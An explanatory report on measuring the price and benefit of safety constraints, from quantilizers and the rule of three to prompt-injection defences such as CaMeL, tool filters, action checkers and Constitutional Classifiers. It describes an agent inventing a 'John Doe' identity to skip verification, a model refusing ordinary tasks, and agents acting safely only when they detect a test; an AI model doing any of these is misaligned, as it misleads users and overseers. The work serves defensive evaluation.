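1. The quantilizer rescales the probabilities it keeps by 1/q and sets the rest to zero. Its probability Q(a) of choosing any option is therefore at most T(a)/q.
2. Multiplying by the cost gives Q(a)c(a) ≤ T(a)c(a)/q for every option.
3. Adding over all options gives E_Q[c] ≤ E_T[c]/q.

The quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. Taylor also proves that no other rule that meets this bound for every possible cost has a higher expected return.

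Suppose experienced drivers take the bridge on 2% of trips, the main road on 48% and the ring road on 40%, and stay put on the other 10%. The company's return does not include the 50 points of damage that each crossing does to the old bridge.

| Agent | Probability of taking the bridge | Nominal return | Expected hidden damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced drivers | 0.02 | 79.1 | 1 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.04 | 94.2 | 2 |
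| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 0.20 | 95.2 | 10 |
| Always the highest return | 1 | 100 | 50 |

The damage equals the bound in both quantilizer rows because all of it comes from the route with the highest return. With q = 0.5, the agent loses 5.8 points of nominal return, slightly less than under the ban on the bridge. It avoids 48 of the 50 points of damage, and its designer did not need to know that the bridge was fragile.

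The guarantee is weak if the trusted distribution is itself harmful. If the drivers did 1,000 points of hidden damage per trip, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 could do 10,000. The bound also holds only if an option does the same harm no matter who chooses it or how often. A side street that is safe with a few vans a day may become dangerous if an entire fleet uses it.

Quantilizing each decision separately gives a weaker safety bound on longer tasks. With q = 0.5, an agent can make a given sequence of ten decisions 1,024 times more likely than it was under the trusted distribution. To keep the factor at 2, the designer has to rank and sample complete trips instead, which is much harder when there are many possible trips.

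### How capable should an agent with a wrong reward be?

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different starting point. They ask how much information a designer would have to give an extremely capable agent for its reward to be safe, and whether limiting the agent would help.

They compare the agent's true performance with two reference values. The first is the best that a policy can achieve on average if its designer knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. A robot with random, untrained controls, for example, falls over and lies there, which achieves little but is usually harmless. The second is the true performance of an agent that fully knows the environment but optimizes a reward unrelated to the true one. They expect this value to be far lower, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They count performance as catastrophic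 if it falls below a threshold between the two values.

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe reward must carry about the true reward, measured in bits:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(v, ε)

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. *v* is the threshold. The small number ε is the average true value from optimizing an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. D(v, ε) is the KL divergence between coins that land heads with probabilities *v* and ε.

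The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on outcomes, that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, and that these rewards are independent of what the agent can attain. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a reward.

The information requirement can be much smaller than Marklund and colleagues suggest. They argue that it is prohibitive because, in their coding example, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes in case the preferred ones prove unattainable. By their own analysis, however, the divergence depends on the information needed to find one acceptable outcome, which can be far less than a full description of it. With p = 1/1,000,000, v = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the minimum is about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 0.3 megabytes, and halving ε adds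 only about half a million bits. The requirement becomes enormous only if acceptable outcomes are extremely rare or much harder to attain than in this example. The theorem gives only a lower limit, so a designer might need to supply much more in practice.

Their theorem on limiting capability concerns an agent that maximizes

λ × (expected proxy return) − (KL divergence from P₀)

where λ is the strength of optimization and P₀ is a random choice among the policies that would be best for a designer with no specific knowledge. Developers do something similar when they train a language model with a penalty for drifting away from its earlier version. For any number of bits above zero, the theorem guarantees that some proxy carrying no more than that information, combined with some λ above zero, performs better than the uninformed policy. It requires the sets of policies and outcomes to be finite.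 There must also be some chance that the policies in P₀ differ in their true value.

Consider 1,000 delivery plans that look equally good to an uninformed designer. Of these, 500 score 0 on both the proxy and the true reward, and 499 score 1 on both. The last plan scores 2 on the proxy but −10 on the true reward. A plan picked at random has an average true value of 0.49. Under the formula above, the average rises to about 0.75 when λ is near 1.8, then falls to about −1.5 when λ is 5. The quantilizer has a similar peak:

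| Share of plans kept, q | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 1.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.1% | 2.00 | −10.00 |

The proxy reward rises at every step, so it can't be used to tell when the agent has passed the best setting. The theorem proves that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but it doesn't show how to choose them or how large the improvement will be. It also doesn't apply to every proxy. For example, if the one bad plan scored −1,000, the true average would fall at the first small increase in λ.

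The KL term also limits the agent to policies that P₀ might select, the ones that already looked best to the uninformed designer. Marklund and colleagues mostly consider settings where all policies look equally good in advance, so this limit excludes none of them. In other settings, the limit could protect the designer as much as the value of λ does.

### No failures is weak evidence about rare harm

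Suppose the true probability of a serious accident on each trip is *p*, and an agent completes *n* independent trips without one. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
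|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The human demonstrators in the driving task caused no harm in 40 trajectories, but that result alone is consistent with their causing harm in 7% of attempts. The 7% figure holds only if nobody discarded a bad trajectory before counting.

Rare accidents matter when the damage is large. If an accident does 1,000,000 points of damage, 10,000 trips without an accident are still consistent with an expected loss of 300 points per trip, which is 50 times the nominal loss from banning the bridge.

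For a claim about a training method, the independent trials are training runs, not episodes. If five runs all yield safe networks, up to 45% of future runs could still yield unsafe networks.

Showing a benefit is harder still, because it requires comparing two failure rates. If the restricted agent and the baseline agent each complete 10,000 trips without an accident, the rule might be preventing up to three accidents per 10,000 trips, or causing up to three. The test therefore provides no evidence of a benefit, however good the restricted agent's record looks by itself.

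A comparison of accident counts can show a safety benefit only if the baseline agent has enough accidents. If the rule changes nothing and both agents make the same number of trips, each accident is equally likely to involve either agent, so the chance that all *k* accidents involve the baseline agent is 1/2ᵏ. That chance is 12.5% for three accidents, which could easily be luck, and about 3% for five. If the baseline agent has one accident in 10,000 trips, the evaluator needs around 50,000 trips per agent to expect five. Few teams can afford that many trips with real vans, and none should cause accidents just to measure them.

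### Create the hazard on purpose

Evaluators can save most of these trials by producing the hazard themselves. The probability of harm from a hazard is

P(harm) = P(hazard) × P(harm, given the hazard)

Suppose an evaluator stages 300 bridge closures and the restricted agent gets through all of them safely. Its chance of failing during a closure is then at most 1%, with 95% confidence. If records show that the bridge closes on no more than 1% of days, the agent's chance of failing because of a closure is at most 0.01% per trip. Establishing the same limit from ordinary driving would take 30,000 trips without such a failure.

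A staged hazard is valid evidence only under certain conditions:

- **The hazard resembles the real one.** A barrier across an empty road may test something different from a closure in heavy traffic. Evaluators should vary the staging and check some of it against recorded incidents.
- **The agent behaves as it would in use.** An agent that can recognize a staged closure may be careful only when it sees one.
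- **The usual rules for adverse tests hold.** Both agents face the same hazards, and nobody has tuned the constraint on these test cases.
- **The frequency of the hazard comes from other data.** Staged tests reveal how the agents respond to a closure but not how often the bridge closes.

The drawer experiment meets several of these requirements. Both methods used the same base algorithm, had the same number of training interactions and faced the same 14 altered conditions. But Chen and colleagues don't estimate how often a real robot would encounter such conditions, so the 84% and 0% show how the robots respond to them, not what would happen in a typical week.

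The 0.01% limit covers only accidents from bridge closures, not those from black ice or a faulty sensor. A claim about all accidents still requires data from ordinary trips, with the uncertainty that the rule of three implies.

### Can any rule claim a hidden benefit?

A sceptic may object to counting benefits that the return does not record. If a constraint lowers the return and prevents no visible harm, its designer can always say that it prevents an invisible one. The designer could defend a ban on all four routes this way as easily as a ban on the bridge.

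The objection doesn't apply to most of the examples here, though it is right about harms that nobody ever measures. DR-PPO's training objective did not include the cost of straining the joints, but the evaluators recorded that cost in every episode. The agent can't see a hidden performance function, but the people who judge the agent can see it in full. Before the test, they can specify the measure and decide which result would count against the constraint.

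Evaluators should also check whether the agent causes less harm only because it does less. In one driving task from *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, a method called VICRL had 88% less hidden cost than standard SAC (35 versus 299). But its reward was also lower (−14 versus 19), and it failed at the task. Human drivers earned a reward of 14 with no hidden cost, so driving safely did not require failing the task. Reporting harm per completed task would reveal this problem.

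The evaluator can also test a placebo rule, which lowers the return by about as much as the original rule but has no plausible connection with the harm, such as a ban on an arbitrary set of side streets. If hidden damage falls just as much under the placebo, the evaluator can't credit the improvement to the original rule's particular content.

A proof can replace some of this testing, but it still depends on measurement. The quantilizer's guarantee covers every non-negative cost, including harms that nobody has imagined, but it limits them only to a multiple of what the trusted distribution already causes. If experienced drivers have made 1,000 trips without a serious accident, their true accident rate could still be 0.3%, and the limit for a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would then be 3%.

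If nobody can measure, stage or bound a harm, the evaluator should record the benefit as unknown. Entering zero would assume that the rule has no hidden effect, and a positive number would assume the benefit that the designer needs to show. The rule might also do unmeasured harm, for instance by sending more vans past a school on the main road.

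## Price the restrictions on language-model agents

A language-model agent that answers email or books travel has no natural return, so researchers usually use the share of ordinary tasks it completes in place of nominal return. The loss from a restriction is then the drop in this share. The safety benefit is the drop in harm when inputs are hostile or when the agent breaks its operator's rules.

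Much of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in office software, banking, messaging and travel. Its test runs can include **prompt injection**, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

### Measure success and harm on the same tasks

An agent can have a low attack success rate because it does very little. In *CT0* (2026), a guard reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed from 23 to 13 out of 32.

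Lack of ability has a similar effect. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work. With no added defence, GPT-4.1 completed 78.4% of ordinary tasks, and 36.1% of attacks on it succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite completed only 27.8%, and 2.1% of attacks succeeded. The weaker model probably failed at many of the attacker's tasks for the same reasons it failed at the user's. A restriction that makes an agent less capable can therefore also lower the attack success rate, and only the agent's results on ordinary tasks will show the lost ability.

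*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports both measures for several defences on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 45.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 82.9% | 25.4% |
| Classifier that detects injections | 42.1% | 7.9% |
| Tool filter | 69.7% | 6.5% |

The tool filter is a model that reads the task and picks the relevant tools before the agent starts. It stopped about as many attacks as the classifier did. The classifier lowered task completion by 25 points, while the filter caused no detectable drop, although the 95% interval for the undefended agent is wide, from 56.6% to 77.6%.

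However, a fairer test of the tool filter would repeat the user's request for agents with and without the filter. Repeating the request raised completion by 16 points without restricting the agent, so the filter may lower completion even if a comparison with the plain undefended agent doesn't show it.

Replaying recorded runs and counting each blocked task as a failure can overstate both how many tasks a restriction makes an agent fail and how much harm it prevents. An agent that starts with fewer tools may find another way to finish the task or to do harm.

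### Costs that the success rate misses

Two agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how much time and computation they use. *CausalArmor* (2026) measures the extra waiting time on ordinary tasks alongside the completion rate. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) counts tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One secure design had a token overhead of 1.88 times the undefended agent's use. Another completed a comparable share of tasks with an overhead of 29.6 times, because it called its planner with the full history at every step.

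Safeguards use human time as well. Someone has to write the security rules, document the tools and answer requests for confirmation. If an agent asks for confirmation 20 times a day and each answer takes half a minute, its user loses ten minutes a day, even if every task succeeds.

Refusals should be counted separately. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, and suggest that it may have associated the benchmark with attacks. But it completed 67 of the tasks (69.1%) without a defence, so at least some of the refusals must have come from other runs. If a model refuses more often behind a defence only because it recognizes a test, counting those refusals as failures overstates how much the defence reduces task completion in ordinary use. Peters-Gill and colleagues report Fable 5's results both with and without the refusals, so readers can compare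 them.

### CaMeL makes the agent plan before it reads

CaMeL is a defence that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work into three parts:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but none of the untrusted data. It writes a Python program that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
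2. A quarantined model handles the untrusted data, for example by summarizing meeting notes. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks any security rules before each tool call.

Text in an email can influence which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step. The restricted class therefore contains only policies whose possible tool calls are fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. It excludes a policy that reads a colleague's message and then decides what to do based on it, even if the user asked for that.

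Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSafeHarness*, adapted CaMeL to their own test system and ran it with three recent models on AgentDojo tasks:

| Model | Ordinary tasks, no defence | Ordinary tasks, CaMeL | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo V2.5-Pro | 76.7% | 51.9% | 20.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 79.3% | 33.1% | 0% | 0% |
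| Average | 71.5% | 41.0% | 27.4% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but agents using it completed 30.5 percentage points fewer ordinary tasks on average. GLM-5.2 completed 46 points fewer with no measured safety benefit, because none of these attacks worked on it even without CaMeL. Testing only on fixed attacks makes defences and models look safer than they are, since a real attacker can adapt.

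A second re-evaluation of CaMeL, in *SecureClaw* (2026), also found no successful attacks in 629 attempts. CaMeL completed 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own restricted agent completed 59. If both ran on the same model, an unrestricted agent should be able to complete at least 59, so CaMeL loses at least 30 tasks.

Not all of this loss is nominal price, because writing a complete program in advance is difficult, and a poor program fails even when the restriction would allow a good one. These failures are equivalent to a training shortfall. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that giving each agent its own CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The restriction was the same for all five, so the smaller loss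 suggests that better programming recovers part of the lost success. The researchers also had to add the format of each tool's output to its description, because CaMeL's planner can't look at an output before writing code to handle it.

Other losses would remain even with a perfect programmer. *SPA* (2026) tests a similar agent that plans first, with and without checks on where data may flow. The checks lowered completion of ordinary tasks from 53% to 29%. About 53% of runs stopped at a failed check, typically because the plan passed untrusted output to a tool that accepts only more trusted data. Planning first had already limited successful attacks to 4 in 949 runs, so the checks stopped only four more attacks while lowering task completion by 24 percentage points. Testing only the complete system would not have shown how little the checks added against these attacks.

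The measured loss in performance also depends on the choice of tasks. *AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of open-ended tasks, some of which require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. It compared five defences and found much larger losses on these tasks than on AgentDojo. When Li and colleagues ran CaMeL on the benchmark, all three models completed 0% of the tasks, compared with an average of 73.3% without a defence. CaMeL fixes its plan in advance, which is badly suited to such tasks, but a score of zero for every model might also mean that the adapted version was not working properly.

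CaMeL's guarantee covers only the sequence of actions. Protecting the data inside those actions requires additional security rules, which Peters-Gill and colleagues did not use, so their figures leave out any loss in performance the rules would cause. On DecodingTrust-Agent, a benchmark of file, finance and telecom tasks, Li and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered the success rate of injected attacks only from 40.4% to 31.1%, while success on ordinary tasks fell by 13.4 points. It gave no protection on the telecom tasks, where harmful actions use the same customer-service tools as ordinary ones.

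Their own method searches automatically for a combination of written instructions and checks that suits a given model and set of tasks. On AgentDojo, it stopped all the attacks and completed 82.8% of ordinary tasks, 11 percentage points more than an agent with no defence. Like the ferry pass, it combines a restriction with something new, in this case better instructions. Measuring how the checks alone affect the completion of ordinary tasks would require a comparison with an agent that has the same instructions and no checks. CaMeL's limit on the sequence of actions also holds against attacks that nobody has tried, a benefit that these results don't measure.

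### Blocking an action does not complete the task

Many agents rely on a checker that inspects each proposed action, rather than on a plan fixed in advance. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) studied this arrangement on τ-bench, where agents handle customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents must follow rules, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. When the checker rejects an action, it gives a reason, and the agent may revise the action. After three rejections in one turn, the system accepts the last proposal, though this happened in fewer than 1.5% of the checked episodes.

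The study covers 2,970 episodes with two small open models. A task counts as safely completed only if the final result is correct and the agent broke no rule on the way. The table compares agents that had no checker with agents whose checker had the rules in its prompt.

| Model and domain | Completed, no checker | Completed, with checker | Safely completed, no checker | Safely completed, with checker | Tokens used with checker |
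|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times |

The checkers intercepted up to 94.1% of non-compliant proposals, but the safe completion rate stayed below 5% in all but one of the 12 combinations of model, domain and design. The exception, at 5.3%, used a checker that had only general instructions.

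The interception percentage is a share of bad proposals, while the safe-completion percentage is a share of tasks. After a block, the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish, and a single missed violation makes the whole task unsafe. If an agent proposes five violations during a task and the checker independently stops each with probability 0.94, it stops all five only 73% of the time. A checker can also block every violation and still leave the task unfinished, like the filter that keeps the van at the depot whenever the van proposes crossing the bridge.

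Rates of safe completion were just as low or lower without the checkers, so the low rates can't be attributed to them. Blocking also seems to have had little effect on overall success. Agents completed 21.3% of the episodes that had no rejections or tool errors, and 18.7% of those that had rejections but no tool errors. The main drawback of checking in this study was the extra computation, and the benefit was small because the agents could rarely do the task properly.

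The 94.1% interception rate is hard to reconcile with the audit of the finished episodes. At that rate, the checker should intercept about 16 violations for each one it misses. GPT-OSS-20B completed about 72 shop tasks unsafely with the rule-aware checker, so the checker should have intercepted at least 1,150 violations, but Sah and colleagues list only 157 interventions in that setting. The rate probably covers only violations that the checker could recognize.

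The checker would probably miss invented identifiers. In one episode without a checker, a customer hesitated to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with a made-up postcode. The test database accepted this, and the agent completed the task without verifying the customer's identity. Sah and colleagues propose a stricter check that would reject any identifier that did not appear in earlier tool results.

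*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and gave the verifier-tax finding its lowest certainty rating because the finding rests on one unreplicated study. The models in that study have only 9 and 20 billion parameters, and much stronger agents may recover from a rejection more often.

### An output filter with costs measured on live traffic

Benchmark tasks may not resemble what users ask for. Anthropic measured the costs of one safeguard, Constitutional Classifiers, on real conversations with its Claude models. These classifiers are models that screen prompts and responses for dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's own safety training.

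According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks in automated tests from 86% to 4.4%. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that this version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 extra refusals, was not statistically significant.

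Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a two-stage successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A small probe reads the model's internal activations as the model writes and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. They ran the system in the background on live traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%.

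Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% came from differences between the two tests rather than from the new design. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the previous design, it refused only 0.073% of live traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%, but needed much more computation.

A refusal rate is an imperfect measure of lost usefulness, because some of the refused requests may have been dangerous. The filter leaves other answers unchanged, and it can wrongly refuse at most 0.05% of queries. That limit is an average over all users. Scientists may be wrongly refused more often, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If all the refusals fell on the 1% of queries that concern chemistry or biology, 5% of those queries would be refused.

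Cunningham and colleagues give stronger evidence that the new system saves a lot of computing than that it improves protection. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the new system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older design. A single discovery is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is higher than the older design's observed rate of 0.019.

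### The alignment tax as an angle between two directions

Developers also train models to be safer, but this may reduce their general abilities, a loss known as the alignment tax. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines this tax geometrically.

As a language model processes text, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers, or points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that becoming safer means moving these points in one fixed direction, and that improving a skill, such as mathematics, means moving them in another. Let α be the angle between the two directions. Safety training moves the points by a distance of at most *B*, because a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version. If the skill changes by *x*, the largest possible gain in safety is

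x cos α + sin α × √(B² − x²)

Young defines the **tax rate** τ for a single skill as cos²α. For several skills, it is the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the space that the skill directions span. Training can improve safety by up to B√(1 − τ) without changing any of the skills.

Suppose B = 1 and the angle is 120 degrees, so that the two directions partly oppose each other. The tax rate, which is the squared cosine of the angle, is 0.25. Training can gain 0.87 in safety without changing the skill, while the maximum safety gain of 1 lowers the skill by 0.5. At 60 degrees, the tax rate is still 0.25, but the maximum safety gain raises the skill by 0.5. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so the tax rate doesn't distinguish a conflict from a shared benefit. Young says a tax rate of 1 means that any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but this is true only if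 the directions are opposite. The tax rate is also 1 if they coincide, and then safety and skill improve together. Anyone who uses the tax rate should also report the sign of the cosine.

The theory assumes that models represent safety and skills as straight directions. If the true relationship is curved, the angle describes only small changes near the original model. The calculation also averages over inputs, so it provides little information about hostile ones.

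Young predicts that part of the tax shrinks in larger models, because unrelated skills no longer have to share the same few dimensions. If 100 unrelated skills had random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, they would add about 2.4% (100/4,096) to the tax rate. Another part would remain at any size, because some useful knowledge, such as advanced chemistry, also makes a model dangerous. Young suggests testing this by measuring the angles across models of different sizes, but reports no such measurements.

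Like MONA, safety training that changes a model's weights affects which policy is selected but forbids none, because the retrained network could still represent every earlier policy with other weights. The model's score on ordinary tasks can therefore rise or fall. Safety training makes harmful behaviour less likely but not impossible, whereas CaMeL's limit on the agent's plan holds whatever the weights are. Strictly speaking, the nominal price of safety training is zero, and the alignment tax is a measured gap between two policies chosen with different selection objectives.

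### Can an expensive safeguard be kept for the dangerous tasks?

An expensive safeguard would be affordable if only a few tasks needed it. If one task in 1,000 is dangerous and the safeguard makes a task 100 times as expensive, using it only on the dangerous tasks adds about 10% to the total cost. But a person or program has to identify the dangerous tasks, and will make mistakes.

Let *d* be the share of tasks that are dangerous, *h* the share of dangerous tasks that the selector catches, and *f* the share of harmless tasks that it flags by mistake. If the safeguard multiplies the cost of a task by *k*, the extra cost as a share of the original total is

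(k − 1) × (dh + (1 − d)f)

plus the cost of the screening itself. With d = 0.1% and k = 100, the results without screening costs are:

| Dangerous tasks caught | Harmless tasks flagged | Extra cost | Dangerous tasks left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19% | 10% |
| 90% | 1% | 108% | 10% |
| 99% | 5% | 504% | 1% |

Even a 1% false-alarm rate more than doubles the total cost, because harmless tasks are far more common than dangerous ones. In that row, about 92% of the tasks that receive the expensive treatment don't need it.

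The tasks that the selector misses limit the safety benefit. If the selector catches 90% of dangerous tasks and the safeguard prevents 99% of the harm in those, the system prevents 89.1% of the harm, assuming the missed tasks are no worse than the others. A perfect safeguard would raise this only to 90%, so past a certain point money is better spent on the selector.

Selection can work when the second stage is cheap, as in Anthropic's two-stage filter, whose probe passes on about 110 exchanges for each one that the system finally flags. If a safeguard made each exchange it handled 100 times as expensive, passing on 5.5% of traffic would add more than five times the original cost. Screening can also be a large expense. In an earlier version of the filter, the first stage was a small language model and accounted for about 77% of the filter's total cost.

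A designer can set a limit on false alarms. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, describe a filter that estimates, as a model writes, the probability that the finished response will be safe. It removes any next token that would bring this probability below a threshold *c*. They prove that the share of safe responses it disturbs is at most

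c / (1 − c) × average of (1 − p)/p

where *p* is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a given prompt safely. The average is over prompts, weighted by how often they lead to safe responses. If *p* is 0.99 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most about 1% of safe responses, and a threshold of 0.9 at most about 9%. For prompts where *p* is only 0.5, the limit at a threshold of 0.5 is 100%, so it guarantees nothing for the riskiest prompts.

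The proof also requires the true probabilities. When only estimates are available, Einbinder and colleagues choose the threshold using a separate set of safe responses, which again limits false alarms. If the estimates are too optimistic, the filter can miss harmful responses, and neither method limits how many.

Those misses may be concentrated in the cases that matter most. Li and colleagues note that a copy of the agent's own model can flag only the injected instructions that the model itself would recognize. The selector then tends to fail on the same inputs as the agent. An attacker can make this worse by disguising a dangerous task as a routine one, so a catch rate measured on undisguised tasks will be too high.

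Permissions avoid some of these mistakes. A company can give the power to make payments to one carefully checked agent and have all the others send it payment requests. The resource-intensive checks then cover every payment, and no classifier has to predict which ones are dangerous. This works less well if the harm comes through everyday tools, as in the telecom tasks.

Some harm also comes from combinations of actions. In the finance tasks of Li and colleagues, selling an asset and paying an outside account were each allowed, but together they could empty the customer's account. The checks their method produced for one model recorded earlier actions and blocked whichever action would complete the pair. If a selector had judged each action separately, neither would have appeared to need the expensive safeguard.

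## Decide whether the constraint is worth its price

The ban on the bridge loses 6 points when the bridge is open and gains 260 when it is closed, so whether the company should adopt it depends on how often the bridge closes. The company may not know this, but it can calculate how often the bridge would have to close for the ban to be worthwhile.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the bridge is closed on a given trip. On average, the ban gains 260p points per trip from closures and loses 6(1 − p) points when the bridge is open. It pays when

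260p > 6(1 − p)

which is the same as p > 6/266, or about 2.3%. This is the **break-even probability**. For a single adverse condition, the general formula is

break-even probability = nominal price / (nominal price + benefit in the adverse condition)

The break-even closure rate stays at 2.3% if we add 1,000 to every return or multiply every return by 10, so it avoids the problems of stating the lost return as a percentage. A permanent ban did badly over 100 trips with at most one closure because a closure rate of at most 1% is below break-even.

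A rule can pass this test and still be a poor choice. Banning all the roads has a break-even probability of 33%. If the bridge were closed half the time, staying put would return 0 on average and taking the bridge would return −50, so the rule would be better than no rule. But the rule also bans the main road, which would return 77.

The nominal price is often uncertain. If five pairs of training runs give it a 95% interval from 2.4 to 9.6 points, the break-even probability lies between 0.9% and 3.6%. The size of the loss is usually much less certain, and an error by a factor of ten changes the answer a lot:

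| Benefit when the bridge is closed | Break-even probability | As a frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 18.8% | 1 trip in 5 |
| 260 | 2.3% | 1 trip in 44 |
| 2,600 | 0.23% | 1 trip in 434 |

If the three values are equally likely, the designer should use their average, 962, rather than the middle value. The break-even probability is then 0.6%, because the largest loss accounts for most of the average.

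The formula also requires the lost return and the benefit to come from the same two conditions. The worst-case benefit of 150, which applies when a landslide could cut the main road's return to −50, does not come from any single event, so the company has to give closures and landslides separate probabilities. If landslides happen on 1% of trips, the ban is worthwhile when closures happen on more than 2.8%.

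### Weather forecasters use the same rule

Meteorologists have used this kind of reasoning since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* explains the cost-loss model, in which a user can pay a cost *C* to avoid a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. Acting always costs *C*, and not acting costs *pL* on average, so the user should act when *p* exceeds *C/L*. Published estimates of this ratio include 0.03 for drying raisins and 0.125 for gritting winter roads.

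The simple ratio for the bridge ban is 6/300, or 2.0%. This is slightly too low because the main road prevents only part of the loss. When the bridge closes, an agent on the main road still loses 34 points to traffic. Richardson's general version divides by the preventable loss, 300 − 34 = 266, which again gives 2.3%.

With the weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return, the agent also left the bridge at a worst-case weight of 6/266. A designer who gives the worst case a weight of 10% therefore acts as though the bridge were closed on one trip in ten. The weight can be read as the probability of a closure because a closure is the worst condition for both routes. If the worst conditions differed, the same weight would be the probability of a different event on each route.

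With a forecast, the company can ban the bridge only on risky days. Suppose the bridge is closed on 10% of days, so a permanent ban returns 90.6 on average. If a warning system predicts 90% of closures and gives a false alarm on 5% of open days, an agent that avoids the bridge only after a warning averages 93.1. If the system predicts only 80% of closures, the agent averages 90.5, slightly less than under the permanent ban. This is because the probability of a closure on a day without a warning is then 2.29%, just above the break-even point of 2.26%.

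A warning threshold that suits one user may be useless to another. Richardson found that a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead had no value for users with cost-loss ratios below 0.2. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could apply their own threshold.

The rule assumes calibrated forecasts, meaning that the bridge closes on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions without consistent critical slowing down* (2026) notes this assumption and reports the highest value that any tested threshold achieved at each cost-loss ratio, instead of using the ratio as the operating threshold. A road crew that had to choose its threshold in advance might do worse.

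Experts' estimates can also fall on both sides of the break-even point. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a closure at 1% and another at 4%. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, show that the right way to combine such estimates depends on how they arose. If one engineer has the right model of the river, and each is equally likely to be that engineer, the right estimate is the average, 2.5%, which favours the ban. If both started from the same estimate of 2% and then saw independent evidence, the right method is to multiply their odds and divide by the odds of the starting estimate. This gives 2.0%, which favours the bridge.

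All these thresholds are based on average returns. The University of Utah course notes *Meteorology 5540* warn that following the cost-loss rule can leave a user unprotected against a rare event that would ruin them. Richardson addresses this by replacing money with utility, a measure of how much each outcome matters to the user. Risk-averse users then protect themselves at lower probabilities. If the company has 250 points in reserve and judges outcomes by the logarithm of its wealth, a common model of risk aversion, its break-even probability falls from 2.3% to 0.9%.

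### Rules for when the probability is unknown

Researchers have proposed several decision rules that do not require a value for *p*. The table applies five of them to the four routes. The agent may take any route but may not randomize.

| Rule | Setting | Route taken |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize worst-case return | None | Main road or ring road |
| Minimize the largest regret | None | Main road |
| Meet a target with the least fragility | Target of 95 | Bridge |
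| Meet a target with the least fragility | Target of 90 | Main road |
| Meet a target with the least fragility | Target of 80 | Main road or ring road |
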